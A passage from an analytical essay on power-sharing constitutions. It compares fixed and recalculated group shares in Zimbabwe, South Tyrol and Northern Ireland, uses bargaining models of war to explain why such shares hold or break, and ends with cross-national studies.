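Many whites cared more about land than about seats. At independence, about 6,000 white farmers owned roughly two-fifths of the country. The Lancaster House constitution allowed the state to take under-used land for resettlement, but only with "prompt payment of adequate compensation". Owners could send this money abroad, and they could also go to court. For ten years, only a unanimous Assembly could weaken these protections.

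The government therefore mostly bought land from willing sellers, partly with British money. By 1990 it had resettled around 50,000 families, far fewer than its target of 162,000. The ten years ended that April. According to *Zimbabwe Eleven Years After*, parliament removed the expired safeguards from the constitution in June, and in December it amended the Bill of Rights to prepare for faster redistribution.

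Most white farmers nevertheless kept their land for another decade. The large seizures began in 2000, after a strong new opposition party had emerged and voters had rejected a draft constitution backed by the government. War veterans and ZANU-PF supporters occupied farms with official support. The Supreme Court ruled against the seizures, and the government forced the chief justice into early retirement in 2001.

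In 2005, parliament removed landowners' remaining legal protection. The Independent's *Zimbabwe votes for final steps to seize white farms* reported that a constitutional amendment, passed by 103 votes to 29, abolished freehold titles and ended the right to appeal against expropriation. The justice minister said it would stop 5,000 evicted farmers from obstructing redistribution. The amendment needed 100 votes, but ZANU-PF had won only 78 of the 120 elected seats that year. The other votes came from traditional chiefs and members who owed their seats to the president.

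The ten-year rule may have made the later seizures worse by preserving a very unequal distribution of land that black Zimbabweans had fought a war to change. But the rule does not explain why the government moved slowly in the 1990s, when it had the legal power to go faster. In 2020 the government agreed to pay former owners 3.5 billion dollars for buildings and other improvements, but not for the land, and by 2025 it had paid only a small part of that sum.

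### What an end date gives each side

When fixed shares have an end date, the majority can reasonably wait for it instead of breaking the agreement. Mugabe disliked the white seats, but they did him little harm, and he knew when he could lawfully remove them. The Patriotic Front would have found a permanent guarantee much harder to accept. East Pakistan's leaders had no end date to wait for. The West could block an amendment with its half of the seats, so the East had to rely on a general to change the rules by decree.

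A minimum term gives the minority time to sell property, find new allies or leave, and it makes the guarantee easier to obtain. But the minority's bargaining position weakens as the end of the term approaches, because the majority can get what it wants by waiting. Zimbabwe's whites had almost no say in what replaced their seats in 1987. A minority that wants lasting protection, such as independent courts or a high threshold for changing property rights, has to secure it before the term ends. Even those protections may fail, as they did for Zimbabwe's farmers.

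The terms of the deadline also matter. The Taif Agreement promised to end Lebanon's sectarian seats but set no date. Burundi's constitution set a date for reviewing its quotas but did not say what would happen if senators did nothing. The Lancaster House agreement automatically lowered the vote needed to amend the reserved seats after seven years, so the majority no longer needed the consent of the people who held them.

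Zimbabwe's change was peaceful for other reasons besides the end date. The 20 white seats carried no veto, so abolishing them hardly affected who governed, and by 1987 whites no longer controlled the army. In Pakistan, the change threatened to transfer control of the state, and the side that would have lost it still controlled the army.

An end date for parity might have helped Pakistan if the 1956 constitution had also specified what would replace it, such as a double majority for constitutional changes. The two wings would then have agreed on how to protect the West before an election showed who had won. But Pakistan's generals and presidents discarded two constitutions between 1958 and 1969, and they might have ignored a deadline too.

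## South Tyrol and Northern Ireland: shares that change with numbers

Some power-sharing systems recalculate each group's share as its numbers change. The Italian province of South Tyrol divides public jobs and some public money among German, Italian and Ladin speakers according to a regular count of each group. Northern Ireland allocates most ministries according to the parties' seats in the Assembly, so a party that gains seats can expect more ministries. But it also has fixed rules that give two leaders equal power and give a veto each to unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. These fixed rules caused its long periods without a government.

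### Public jobs and the language count

Italy annexed South Tyrol from Austria after the First World War, and the Fascist government banned German-language schools and encouraged Italians to settle there. The autonomy statute of 1948 gave most powers to a larger region, where Italian speakers were 71.5 per cent of the population and could easily outvote German speakers (Alber and Zwilling 2022, *A Primer on the Autonomy of South Tyrol*). Separatists blew up electricity pylons in 1961. A second statute, in force since 1972, moved many powers to the province of South Tyrol and introduced proportional quotas for public jobs.

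According to *Autonomy Report South Tyrol 2025* (Carlà, Engl and colleagues, 2025), the quotas were meant to correct the exclusion of German and Ladin speakers from public office under Fascism, and to make applicants compete only within their own language group. The table compares each group's share in four counts with its share of public jobs.

| Group | 1971 | 1991 | 2011 | 2024 | Public jobs, 2023 |
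|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 62.9% | 68.0% | 69.4% | 68.6% | 68.3% |
| Italian | 33.3% | 27.7% | 26.1% | 27.0% | 28.3% |
| Ladin | 3.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 3.4% |

If the 1972 statute had frozen the shares of the previous year's census, Italian speakers would now hold a third of the jobs but make up 27 per cent of the population. Their relative weight, meaning their jobs per person divided by everyone else's, would be (33.3 ÷ 27.0) ÷ (66.7 ÷ 73.0), or 1.35. With regular recalculation, it is (28.3 ÷ 27.0) ÷ (71.7 ÷ 73.0), or about 1.07. Freezing the shares would have created only a modest imbalance in South Tyrol, because the groups' sizes have changed slowly.

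The match is less exact within particular services. German speakers hold 85 per cent of jobs in the road service, and Italian speakers hold a third of jobs in the provincial offices. Carlà and colleagues also describe exceptions that help fill vacancies. An employer can give one group more posts than its quota allows and restore the balance later, and new health workers can have five years to prove that they speak both languages.

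Seats in the provincial government depend instead on how many council members each group has. In 2023, Italian speakers won only 5 of the 35 council seats, or 14 per cent, partly because they vote at lower rates. A fixed share would have protected them from the effects of low turnout. The Ladins, by contrast, are guaranteed at least one council seat.

South Tyrol also has a weak group veto. A majority of a group's council members can request a separate vote by language group if they think a bill threatens the group's equality or culture. If two-thirds of the group vote against the bill and it still passes, they can challenge it before Italy's Constitutional Court. According to Carlà and colleagues, members have used this procedure only twice, both times on behalf of the Ladins. Italian-speaking members have been too divided to use it.

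### How people declare a group

South Tyrol now uses two declarations. The first is an anonymous count of resident Italian citizens, held about every ten years, which sets the size of the quotas. The law requires people to take part but sets no penalty for refusing. The second is a personal declaration, which residents can make from the age of 14 and need in order to claim a job under the quotas. A court in Bolzano keeps it on file.

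People who feel they belong to none of the three groups can declare themselves "other", but they must then affiliate with one of the three. The authorities count them in that group when calculating the quotas. In 2011, according to Alber and Zwilling, 1.7 per cent of the population chose "other". Of these, 56 per cent affiliated with the German group, 39 per cent with the Italian group and 5.5 per cent with the Ladin group. Nobody can declare two groups. In 2011, Elena Artioli, a member of the provincial council, went to court for the right to declare herself both German and Italian, the local news site stol.it reported.

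The penalties for refusing to declare a group used to be harsher. Until 1991 there was no "other" category, and each person's census answer also served as a personal declaration. Stojanović describes the case of Alexander Langer, who led the protest against the 1981 census and lost his job as a public school teacher that year. He was later elected to the European Parliament, but officials barred him from running for mayor of Bolzano in 1995. In 1999, Italy's highest court of appeal held that people cannot be barred from standing for election because they refuse to declare a group, but the ruling applied only to the parties in that case. People who refuse altogether still cannot compete for jobs under the quotas.

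### Whether people declare strategically

The quotas give some bilingual people a reason to choose the group with less competition. Suppose an office has seven posts for German speakers, with 40 applicants, and three for Italian speakers, with nine applicants. Someone who could credibly claim either group would have about a one in six chance as a German speaker and a one in three chance as an Italian speaker. Waiting periods make it difficult to switch groups for a particular job. According to Stojanović, a personal declaration takes effect after 18 months. People can change it only after five years, and the change takes effect two years later.

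Many people could plausibly choose either group. *Südtiroler Sprachbarometer 2025* (Colletti and Lombardo, 2025), a survey by the provincial statistics institute, estimates that 26,300 people aged 16 or over have both German and Italian as mother tongues. About 16,200 of them feel they belong to the German group. The Italian share rose by 0.9 percentage points between 2011 and 2024, equivalent to about 4,000 declarations, so bilingual people's choices could easily affect the shares more than a decade of population change does.

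There is little direct evidence of how many people declare strategically. Alber and Zwilling write that newcomers affiliate with a group "for instrumental purposes", but they do not estimate how many. In Italy's national school tests, fewer than 60 per cent of South Tyrol's pupils report speaking mainly German at home, while the German group's share in the count is 69 per cent. But the tests include foreign pupils, whom the count leaves out, and pupils from bilingual homes.

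The best evidence against widespread strategic behaviour comes from 2011, the first time the count had no personal consequences. The German share was 69.4 per cent, almost the same as in 2001. Richard Theiner, then leader of the SVP, the main German-speaking party, argued that this disproved claims that opportunism had strongly influenced earlier results (stol.it). He was probably right about large-scale opportunism, although some people may have repeated their earlier answer. An anonymous declaration can still help a group win a larger quota, but one answer among 450,000 makes almost no difference, so strategic answers would matter only if many people coordinated them.

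The count still affects public funds, jobs and the membership of official bodies, as stol.it explained when the 2024 results came out. Before the 2011 count, the Italian-speaking deputy governor warned politicians against exploiting it. Recent arguments over the count have been fairly mild, probably because the shares have barely changed. A group that expected to lose a tenth of all public jobs at the next count would have much more reason to dispute the method.

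The quotas also depend on who is counted. Foreign citizens were almost 10 per cent of residents in 2020, about twice the Ladin share, but they do not affect the quotas. Carlà and colleagues also describe a rule that people must live in the region for four years before they can vote in provincial elections, which lawmakers introduced to stop sudden immigration from changing the political balance. An adjustable share therefore gives existing groups a reason to restrict who is counted.

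Some people still think the system is unfair, even though the quotas match the size of each group. Colletti and Lombardo found that 72 per cent of German speakers and 53 per cent of Italian speakers think the quotas contribute to peaceful coexistence. Forty-six per cent of Italian speakers feel their group is at a disadvantage overall, compared with 20 per cent of German speakers. Yet Italian speakers hold slightly more public jobs than their share of the population would give them. Some of their discontent probably comes from comparing their position with the past, when they controlled much more of the administration.

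### Ministries by formula

Northern Ireland's system comes from the Belfast, or Good Friday, Agreement of April 1998, which largely ended three decades of violence. Voters share a common roll and do not have to declare a group. Most ministries go to parties in proportion to their seats, under the D'Hondt formula.

The formula divides each party's seats by one more than the number of ministries it already has, and the party with the highest result chooses next. The table applies it to the 2022 election, with seven ministries to fill.

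| Party | Seats | Divided by 2 | Divided by 3 | Ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinn Féin (nationalist) | 27 | 13.5 | 9 | 3 |
| DUP (unionist) | 25 | 12.5 | 8.3 | 2 |
| Alliance (other) | 17 | 8.5 | 5.7 | 1 |
| UUP (unionist) | 9 | 4.5 | 3 | 1 |
| SDLP (nationalist) | 8 | 4 | 2.7 | 0 |

The seven highest numbers are 27, 25, 17, 13.5, 12.5 and the two 9s, which give the division of ministries in the last column. The SDLP fell one seat short of a ministry. The Assembly fills an eighth ministry, justice, by a separate vote, and in 2024 it also went to Alliance.

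This is the liberal form of power-sharing, since any party with enough seats qualifies. It also avoids long coalition talks like Belgium's, because a party entitled to a ministry can take it without the other parties' permission. But the formula applies only after the Assembly has a First Minister and a deputy First Minister, and different rules apply to those two posts.

### Two equal leaders and three designations

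Northern Ireland's First Minister and deputy First Minister have the same powers, and neither can stay in office without the other. When members of the Assembly take their seats, they designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. Since 2007, the largest party in the largest designation has nominated the First Minister, and the largest party in the second-largest designation has nominated the deputy. But if the largest party in the whole Assembly is not in the largest designation, that party nominates the First Minister.

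Designation also matters in key votes. According to Stojanović, a measure can pass either by a double majority, with majorities of unionists, nationalists and the whole Assembly, or with 60 per cent of all votes and at least 40 per cent in each of the two main designations. In 2022, the Assembly had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. A measure backed by all the nationalists, all the others and 14 unionists would have 67 of the 90 votes and still fail, because 14 is just under 40 per cent of the unionists.

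The others' votes count towards the overall total but cannot replace the consent of either main group. If each designation voted as a bloc, any two of the three could pass an ordinary decision, so each would have a Shapley-Shubik index of one third. In a key vote, unionists and nationalists would each have an index of one half and the others would have zero.

Members have sometimes changed designation to get around the rule. In November 2001, three Alliance members temporarily designated themselves as unionists to help elect the unionist leader David Trimble as First Minister. A later reform bars members from changing designation during an Assembly term unless they also change party.

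### The 2021 census and the 2022 election

Protestants were about two-thirds of the population when Northern Ireland was created in 1921. In the 2021 census, Catholics outnumbered Protestants for the first time. By religion or upbringing, 45.7 per cent of people were Catholic and 43.5 per cent were Protestant or from another non-Catholic Christian background. Most unionists are Protestant and most nationalists are Catholic, but no seat or ministry depends on the census. People still argue about the figures because of what they might mean for a future referendum on Irish unity.

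The Assembly elections show a different trend.

| Designation | 1998 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unionist | 58 (54%) | 40 (44%) | 37 (41%) |
| Nationalist | 42 (39%) | 39 (43%) | 35 (39%) |
| Other | 8 (7%) | 11 (12%) | 18 (20%) |

Sinn Féin became the largest party in May 2022 without gaining a seat, because the DUP fell from 28 seats to 25. Nationalists as a whole had the same share of seats as in 1998. The parties that are neither unionist nor nationalist had grown, and Alliance alone rose from 8 seats to 17 between 2017 and 2022. If the 1998 agreement had fixed the unionists' share of seats at 54 per cent, each unionist voter would now have about 1.7 times as much representation as each other voter. This assumes that unionists are now 41 per cent of voters, as their seats in 2022 suggest, so that the ratio is (54 ÷ 41) ÷ (46 ÷ 59).

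The formula for allocating ministries adjusted to these changes without amendment, but the designation rules did not. Alliance gained ministers, while its Assembly members' votes still counted for less in key decisions. Surveys suggest the affected group is larger than the Assembly figures imply. In a 2014 survey that Stojanović cites, 40 per cent of people described themselves as neither unionist nor nationalist.

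Sinn Féin's lead entitled it to the post of First Minister, although unionists were still the largest designation. The title brought no extra formal powers, but parties had come to value it for its own sake. The DUP had long urged unionists to vote DUP to keep Sinn Féin from coming first. Recalculating shares can thus turn an election into a contest between groups even when only a title is at stake.

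### Two long closures

In January 2017, Sinn Féin's Martin McGuinness resigned as deputy First Minister in a dispute over a costly renewable-heating scheme. His resignation forced the DUP's Arlene Foster out as First Minister. Sinn Féin refused to replace him, and the parties then disagreed over other matters, including an Irish language law. Northern Ireland had no executive until January 2020.

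The DUP did the same in February 2022, when its First Minister resigned in protest at post-Brexit checks on goods from Great Britain. After the May election, it refused to nominate a deputy First Minister and blocked the election of a Speaker. It returned in February 2024 after the British government promised to reduce the checks, and Sinn Féin's Michelle O'Neill then became the first nationalist First Minister.

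These periods are usually called suspensions, although the British government did not formally suspend the institutions as it had between 2002 and 2007. Counting all interruptions, Northern Ireland had no working devolved government for about 40 per cent of the time between December 1999 and February 2024.

Sinn Féin had 30 per cent of the seats after the 2017 election and the DUP had 28 per cent after the 2022 one, and each could keep Northern Ireland's executive closed on its own. Neither dispute was about how many seats or ministries each group should have. Three Serb delegates can similarly stop Bosnia's House of Peoples. Adjusting seats to match votes does not prevent deadlock if one party can still block a government from forming.

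The British government made these closures less dangerous, and perhaps easier to prolong. Civil servants kept public services running. The parliament in London passed budgets and, in 2019, legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland, which the DUP had vetoed in the Assembly. Bernadaux (2020), in *The Relative Success of Consociational Institutions in Deeply Divided Societies*, credits British, Irish and American support for making Northern Ireland more stable than Lebanon. That is a reasonable explanation for the lasting peace, but her description of the political system as "highly stable" fits less well with an Assembly that had just been closed for three years.

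The formula for ministries deals with refusals much better. If a party turns down a ministry, the choice passes to the next party in line. In 2016, the UUP and SDLP went into opposition, and the executive formed without them. If the same principle had applied to the deputy First Minister in 2022, the UUP could have nominated a unionist when the DUP refused. Unionists would have kept their guaranteed office, but it would have gone to a party with 9 seats instead of one with 25. Many DUP voters would probably have complained, like Croat parties in Bosnia, that the person in their group's seat did not represent them.

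## Why a fixed share holds or breaks as populations change

The shared government of Cyprus collapsed after three years, while Belgium has kept equal numbers of ministers from each group for 56 years. The groups' relative numbers changed little in either country over that time, so population change cannot fully explain the difference. Political scientists who study war use a simple bargaining model that helps explain it. In this model, each side compares a settlement with what it could expect to get by fighting.

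### The range of shares both sides accept

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two parties dividing 100 dollars. If they cannot agree, each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 30 dollars on average to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each side more than 30. Because both sides lose something by fighting, such a bargain nearly always exists, and Fearon asks why the parties sometimes fail to reach it.

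The same reasoning applies to two groups sharing power. Suppose that group A would win a fight with probability p and that the winner would take all the power. Fighting would cost A an amount a and group B an amount b, both measured as fractions of what winning is worth. A can expect p − a from fighting and will refuse anything less. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it will let A have anything up to p + b. Both sides therefore prefer a share s for A to fighting when

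p − a < s < p + b.

The table applies this to a group A that holds a fixed half of the power.

| Situation | A's chance of winning | Cost to A | Cost to B | Range both accept | Half share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 | Holds |
| A weakens | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Breaks |
| A weakens, but an outside guarantor adds 0.15 to B's cost | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.2 to 0.55 | Holds |
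| A weakens further, with the same guarantor | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.45 | Breaks |

When the half share breaks, B would rather fight than leave A with half. A could still avoid war by agreeing to a smaller share, because both sides would prefer A having between 0.2 and 0.4 to fighting. A constitution that makes the share very hard to change can block such an agreement. The Cypriot constitution went furthest, prohibiting changes to its basic articles even if both communities agreed.

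Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, models two states that exchange offers until they agree or one attacks. If the existing division is close to what fighting would probably produce, neither side can gain enough from war to make up for its losses, and the risk of war is zero. The risk generally rises as the gap widens. Equal shares therefore have no special advantage. If two groups' strength is split 80 to 20, dividing power 80 to 20 should be safer than dividing it equally.

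In Powell's model, war also requires each side to be unsure how willing the other is to fight. Disagreement about strength can have a similar effect. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is still 0.5, while B believes A's chance is 0.3. If fighting would lose each group the equivalent of a 0.1 share, A will refuse any share below 0.4, and B will refuse to give A more than 0.4. If they disagreed any more than this, no share would be acceptable to both. The groups could try to resolve the disagreement by talking, but Fearon points out that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

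A group can also hide its decline. Toft's *The State of the Field* describes a 1956 estimate of Lebanon's population that left out many Muslims. The Maronites controlled the process, and few people trusted the result. Lebanon's communities therefore had no agreed figure for negotiating a new ratio, although they could probably still judge one another's armed strength.

The formula assumes that the groups can divide power as finely as they like, which is difficult with an office held by one person. Fearon mentions the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War. The rival candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, but nobody would have accepted that. Bosnia's rotating chair is a compromise in which the groups do take turns.

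### Why a declining group may fight early

A's share would always stay within the range if it could shrink in step with A's strength. But A may want a promise that its share will not shrink, and B may be unable to make one that A can believe. Once B is stronger, it can demand more, and A will have to accept because it would get even less by fighting. No higher authority can enforce the original terms. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, and it can arise even if both sides are honest about their strength and want to avoid war. In his account, the declining side attacks because of the peace terms it expects to face later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

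Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the decline has to be. Suppose war would destroy 20 per cent of what the groups are fighting over. If A has an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.40 of the original value, from fighting now. Now suppose A expects its chance to fall to 0.2 very soon. B could then expect 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, from fighting and would not accept less. That would leave A with at most 0.36, so A does better by fighting at once. Both groups would prefer a permanent equal division, which would give each of them 0.50, but B cannot bind itself to respect it.

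If A's chance of winning were going to fall only to 0.3, B could expect 0.56 from fighting and A might keep 0.44, so A would wait. With these costs, A would fight now only if its chance were going to fall by more than 25 percentage points. The calculation assumes that both groups care mainly about the long run. Otherwise, B could prevent a fight by giving A a generous share of power before the decline.

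The decline has to be rapid as well as large. A group whose strength slips by half a percentage point a year loses much less by waiting another year than it would by going to war, so differences in birth rates alone are unlikely to start a preventive war. In Lebanon, the sudden growth of the Palestinian armed groups fits this explanation better than the slow rise in the Muslim share of the population.

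A similar problem arises when striking first gives a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.6 if it attacked first and 0.4 if B did, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A then needs a share of at least 0.5 to hold back, and B will let it have no more than 0.5. The range of shares both would accept has shrunk to a single point, although the two groups are equally strong. Dividing the army between the groups, as Burundi did, can make a surprise attack by either side harder.

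Concessions can change how strong each side is. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, because the Finns feared he would use the advantage to demand more. Powell explains that a series of concessions can still keep the peace if each one changes the balance only slightly. The danger is a single concession that changes it sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass.

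The last seat a group needs to block a decision is like that pass. In a chamber of 100 members with a two-thirds rule, a group that goes from 40 seats to 34 keeps its veto. If it loses one more, the majority can amend the constitution and take away its remaining 33 seats. A minority may therefore have good reason to resist a cut that looks trivial. Makarios's amendments would have let Turkish Cypriots keep all 15 of their seats but removed the vetoes they needed to defend them.

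Commitment problems can also keep a war from ending. In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer than Others?*, Fearon (2004) examines governments that offer rebels regional autonomy while the state is weak. The rebels may refuse because they expect the government to break the deal once it recovers. The problem is worse when members of the majority want to settle in the rebels' region, since the government will then face constant pressure to let them. South Tyrol's four-year residence rule for voters partly addresses this fear.

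### What an outside guarantor can add

An outside guarantor adds a penalty to what B already loses by breaking the settlement. Each extra 0.1 of penalty lets A's chance of winning fall by another 0.1 before its half share breaks. A fixed penalty will therefore not protect a group that keeps getting weaker, as the last row of the first table shows.

The majority also has to believe the threat. When A's chance is 0.3, the half share holds only if B expects an extra penalty of at least 0.1. If the penalty is 0.15 but B thinks there is only an even chance that the guarantor will act, the expected penalty is 0.075, which is too little. B has to think the chance is at least two in three. Makarios had good reason to doubt that the three guarantors of Cyprus would act together, since Greece supported his community and Britain's high commissioner was encouraging him to propose amendments.

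The threat may also cover only some breaches. Turkey was prepared to threaten an invasion over a union between Cyprus and Greece, but it did not restore Turkish Cypriots to the cabinet. A majority can therefore remove protections one at a time, so that no single step seems worth a foreign war.

A guarantor that would fight on A's side, rather than only punish B, can break the half share. Suppose a foreign army would raise A's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7. With costs of 0.1, the range becomes 0.6 to 0.8, so the half share breaks because A can get more than half by fighting. This is a risk with any guarantor that is also the patron of one group. When Turkey invaded Cyprus in 1974, it took more than a third of the island for a community that made up 18 per cent of the population.

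The groups also cannot be sure the guarantor will stay, because a foreign government's promise to protect a minority depends on its future interests, just as the majority's promise does. Syria left Lebanon in 2005, and UN peacekeepers left Burundi at the end of 2006, before the ruling party had finished neutralising the Tutsi veto. In Bosnia, the United States now wants to end the role of High Representative.

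Outside guarantors usually become involved where the danger is greatest, so they shouldn't be judged by how often their settlements fail alone. *Making Power-Sharing Work* (Schneckener, 2000) contrasts Belgium, where the language groups negotiated their own settlement, with Cyprus and Bosnia, where foreign mediators wrote the constitution and negotiated mainly with the groups' patron states. Belgium did not need a guarantor partly because its politicians could reach an agreement without one.

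### The cases compared

The table lists one protected group in each settlement. Population figures are estimates unless they come from a census. The figures for Brussels and Northern Ireland are shares of votes and Assembly seats.

| Case and group | Group's size | Guaranteed share | Veto | Who elects its representatives | Outside guarantor | Duration and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon: Christians | About half in 1932; 30–40% now | 6 in 11 seats, then half | Over constitutional amendments, if united | All voters in the district | Syria, until 2005 | Since 1943; reduced after a civil war |
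| Bosnia: Croats | 17% in 1991; 15% in 2013 | One third of the presidency and upper house | Strong | Croat delegates for the upper house; a common roll for the presidency | High Representative; NATO, then EU troops | Since 1995; in force |
| Belgium: French speakers | About 40% | Half of ministers, leaving aside the prime minister | On listed subjects; the alarm bell delays other bills | Coalition parties choose the ministers | None | Since 1970; in force |
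| Brussels: Dutch speakers | 17% of votes | 19% of seats; half of ministers, leaving aside the minister-president | Over forming a government | Anyone who chooses a Dutch-language list | None | Seats fixed since 2004; in force |
| Cyprus: Turkish Cypriots | 18% | 30% of seats and ministers | Over taxes, elections, defence and foreign affairs | Turkish Cypriots only | Britain, Greece and Turkey | 1960–1963; collapsed in fighting |
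| Burundi: Tutsi | About 14% | 40% of the Assembly; half of the Senate | Two-thirds rule, until 2018 | All voters, from mixed party lists | Peacekeepers, until 2006 | Since 2005; seats remain, veto gone |
| Pakistan: the western wing | 44% | Half of seats | Over constitutional amendments | Local councillors under the 1962 constitution; no direct election | None | 1955–1970; ended by decree, followed by war |
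| Zimbabwe: whites | 3% in 1979; 1–2% in 1987 | 20% of seats | Over their own seats, for seven years | White, Asian and mixed-race voters | None | 1980–1987; abolished by law |
| South Tyrol: Italian speakers | 27% | Recalculated; 28% of public jobs | Weak, through the Constitutional Court | All voters | Austria, as patron of the German speakers | Since 1972; adjusts after each count |
| Northern Ireland: nationalists | 39% of Assembly seats | One of two equal leaders; most ministries follow seats | In key votes; one party can close the executive | All voters | Britain and Ireland | Since 1998; long closures |

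A group's degree of over-representation is a poor predictor of how long its share will last. Tutsi have had four to six times as much representation per person as other Burundians for 21 years. West Pakistanis had only 1.3 times as much as East Pakistanis, but parity between the two regions lasted 15 years. This is consistent with the bargaining model, which compares a group's share with its strength, because strength depends on armies, money and allies as well as numbers.

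Cyprus fits the model well. Turkish Cypriots could block taxes and defence policy, but Greek Cypriots had more armed men and did not expect the guarantors to act together. The Turkish Cypriots' share of power was larger than their own strength and the guarantee could support. The power-sharing arrangement broke down in its fourth year, with no important change in population.

Burundi and Zimbabwe fit the model only if s is a share of actual power instead of a share of seats, because a guaranteed number of seats can last a long time if it stops giving the group much power. Burundi's ruling party kept the Tutsi seats but filled them with its own members, so the Tutsi share of power fell along with their control of the army. Zimbabwe's white members could not stop ordinary laws, so Mugabe had little to gain by breaking the agreement early.

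Pakistan's history supports only part of the model. The army refused to accept an election result that gave West Pakistan less than the generals thought they could take by force, as the lower end of the range would predict. But the model does not explain why a military government dominated by West Pakistanis had given up parity a year earlier. The generals also lost the war after India intervened, so a calculation based on the two wings alone would have badly overestimated the generals' strength.

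Lebanon since 2005 is harder to explain. Christians are about a third of citizens, they have no army of their own, and their settlement has lost its guarantor, yet they still hold half the seats. The most likely reason is that the country has more than two sides. Sunni and Shia parties have competed with each other, and both have wanted Christian allies. A divided majority may prefer to leave the minority's share alone, because reopening it would also raise the question of how much each part of the majority should get.

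Belgium can be made to fit by assuming that fighting would be extremely damaging compared with anything the language groups could win. If French speakers had a 0.4 chance of winning and each side would lose 0.4 of the value at stake by fighting, win or lose, both sides would accept any French-speaking share between 0 and 0.8. But such a wide range cannot explain why the share is exactly half or why it has lasted. The exchange of guarantees between the federal government and Brussels is a better explanation.

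This is a general weakness of the model. Nobody has measured p, a and b for these countries independently, so a reader who knows the outcome can usually choose values that produce it. The formula is more useful for identifying what would put a settlement at risk, such as a guarantor's departure or a sudden change in who controls the army.

### Numbers, leaders and habit

Toft explains that the mass armies of the French Revolution raised the military value of a large population, while automatic weapons, tanks and bombers later reduced it. That value rose again after 1945, as civil wars became more common and poorly equipped forces defeated rich armies in colonial wars. Population matters more directly in elections, because every additional adult is a potential voter. A growing group can therefore win office long before it could win a war, and a shrinking group that loses an election may still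 command the army.

The model also treats each group as a single actor, but leaders can gain from conflicts that hurt their own people. Powell describes a faction that chooses war because victory would help it stay in power. Suppose peace gives a group 50 per cent of the power and its leader a 50 per cent chance of keeping office, while war would cut the group's expected share to 40 per cent but raise the leader's chance to 80 per cent. If the leader benefits from the group's share only while in office, the leader's expected share is 25 per cent under peace and 32 per cent under war. Bosnia's main Serb party did something similar, without violence, when it blocked parliament partly to save its own ministers' jobs.

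Leaders who want a compromise may also be unable to get their own side to accept it. Northern Ireland had an earlier power-sharing government in 1974, led by the unionist Brian Faulkner. As Schneckener recounts, most delegates of Faulkner's own party rejected the agreement behind it. He resigned as party leader but stayed on as head of the government. That May, a general strike by Protestant workers brought the government down despite British support for the agreement.

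Habit and legitimacy are harder to put into the formula. Schneckener lists eleven conditions that favour power-sharing, including a shared loyalty, traditions of compromise and leaders who can win their followers' support. He judges that Belgium met all eleven and South Tyrol eight, while Cyprus and the 1974 government in Northern Ireland met none. He concludes that leaders' behaviour mattered more than structural conditions such as the groups' relative size. But he scored these four cases after their outcomes were known, so a close match between scores and outcomes is weaker evidence that the conditions matter.

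The two settlements whose future was still uncertain in 2000 are a better test. Schneckener judged that Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement met five of the eleven conditions and Bosnia's only three, and he thought Northern Ireland's prospects were much better. Both settlements are still in force 26 years later, although both have been deadlocked for long periods. One of his conditions counts against agreements that outsiders impose, yet outside support is probably a large part of why Bosnia's has lasted.

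A fixed share can become harder to remove the longer it lasts, because parties build careers and alliances around it. But if the group's share of power grows further out of line with its share of the population, the arrangement can lose legitimacy and become easier to remove, as happened with Zimbabwe's white seats.

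## What studies of many countries find

Belgium and Burundi differ in too many ways for a comparison of the two to isolate the effect of their power-sharing rules. Political scientists have therefore compared power-sharing across dozens of countries, and sometimes more than a hundred. Many of these studies find that power-sharing makes civil war less likely, although others find no effect or even harm. The results are less encouraging for the corporate form, which names the groups in advance. Very little of this research concerns shares that stayed fixed while populations changed.

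### Why raw comparisons mislead

Countries often adopt power-sharing because they have just had a civil war or fear one. In *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) found in a new dataset covering 1975 to 2010 that rules bringing several groups into government are common in countries with recent conflicts. These countries would have a high risk of war under any constitution.

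Suppose that power-sharing halves the risk of war. Of 200 countries, 100 are dangerous, with a 40 per cent chance of war in the next decade, and 100 are calm, with a 10 per cent chance. Eighty of the dangerous countries adopt power-sharing, but only 20 of the calm ones do.

| | Wars with power-sharing | Wars without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous countries | 16 of 80 | 8 of 20 |
| Calm countries | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
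| All countries | 17 of 100 | 16 of 100 |

The countries with power-sharing have slightly more wars, although power-sharing has halved the risk in each of them.

A raw comparison can also make power-sharing look more effective than it is. Suppose power-sharing has no effect, but leaders who are tired of fighting are the most willing to agree to it. If 80 of the 100 calm countries adopt it and only 20 of the dangerous ones do, 16 of the 100 countries with power-sharing will have a war, compared with 34 of the 100 without it, and power-sharing will seem to have cut the risk by more than half.

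Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for wealth and past wars, or by comparing each country with itself before and after a change. They can also use an instrument, which is something that affects whether a country shares power but has no other influence on the outcome. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* instead directly models the decision to share power, and still finds that sharing power reduces civil conflict.

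Rauh and Mueller (2023) use the timing of power-sharing agreements to estimate their effect on violence. They find that twelve months after a comprehensive agreement, the chance of violence is 20 percentage points lower and its intensity is down 60 per cent. Violence was not already falling before the agreements, and forecasts based on news reports did not predict the drop. This makes it less likely that the wars were ending anyway, although private talks or exhausted armies might not show up in the news. The result also covers a much shorter period than most constitutions are meant to last.

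### Which kinds of power-sharing keep the peace

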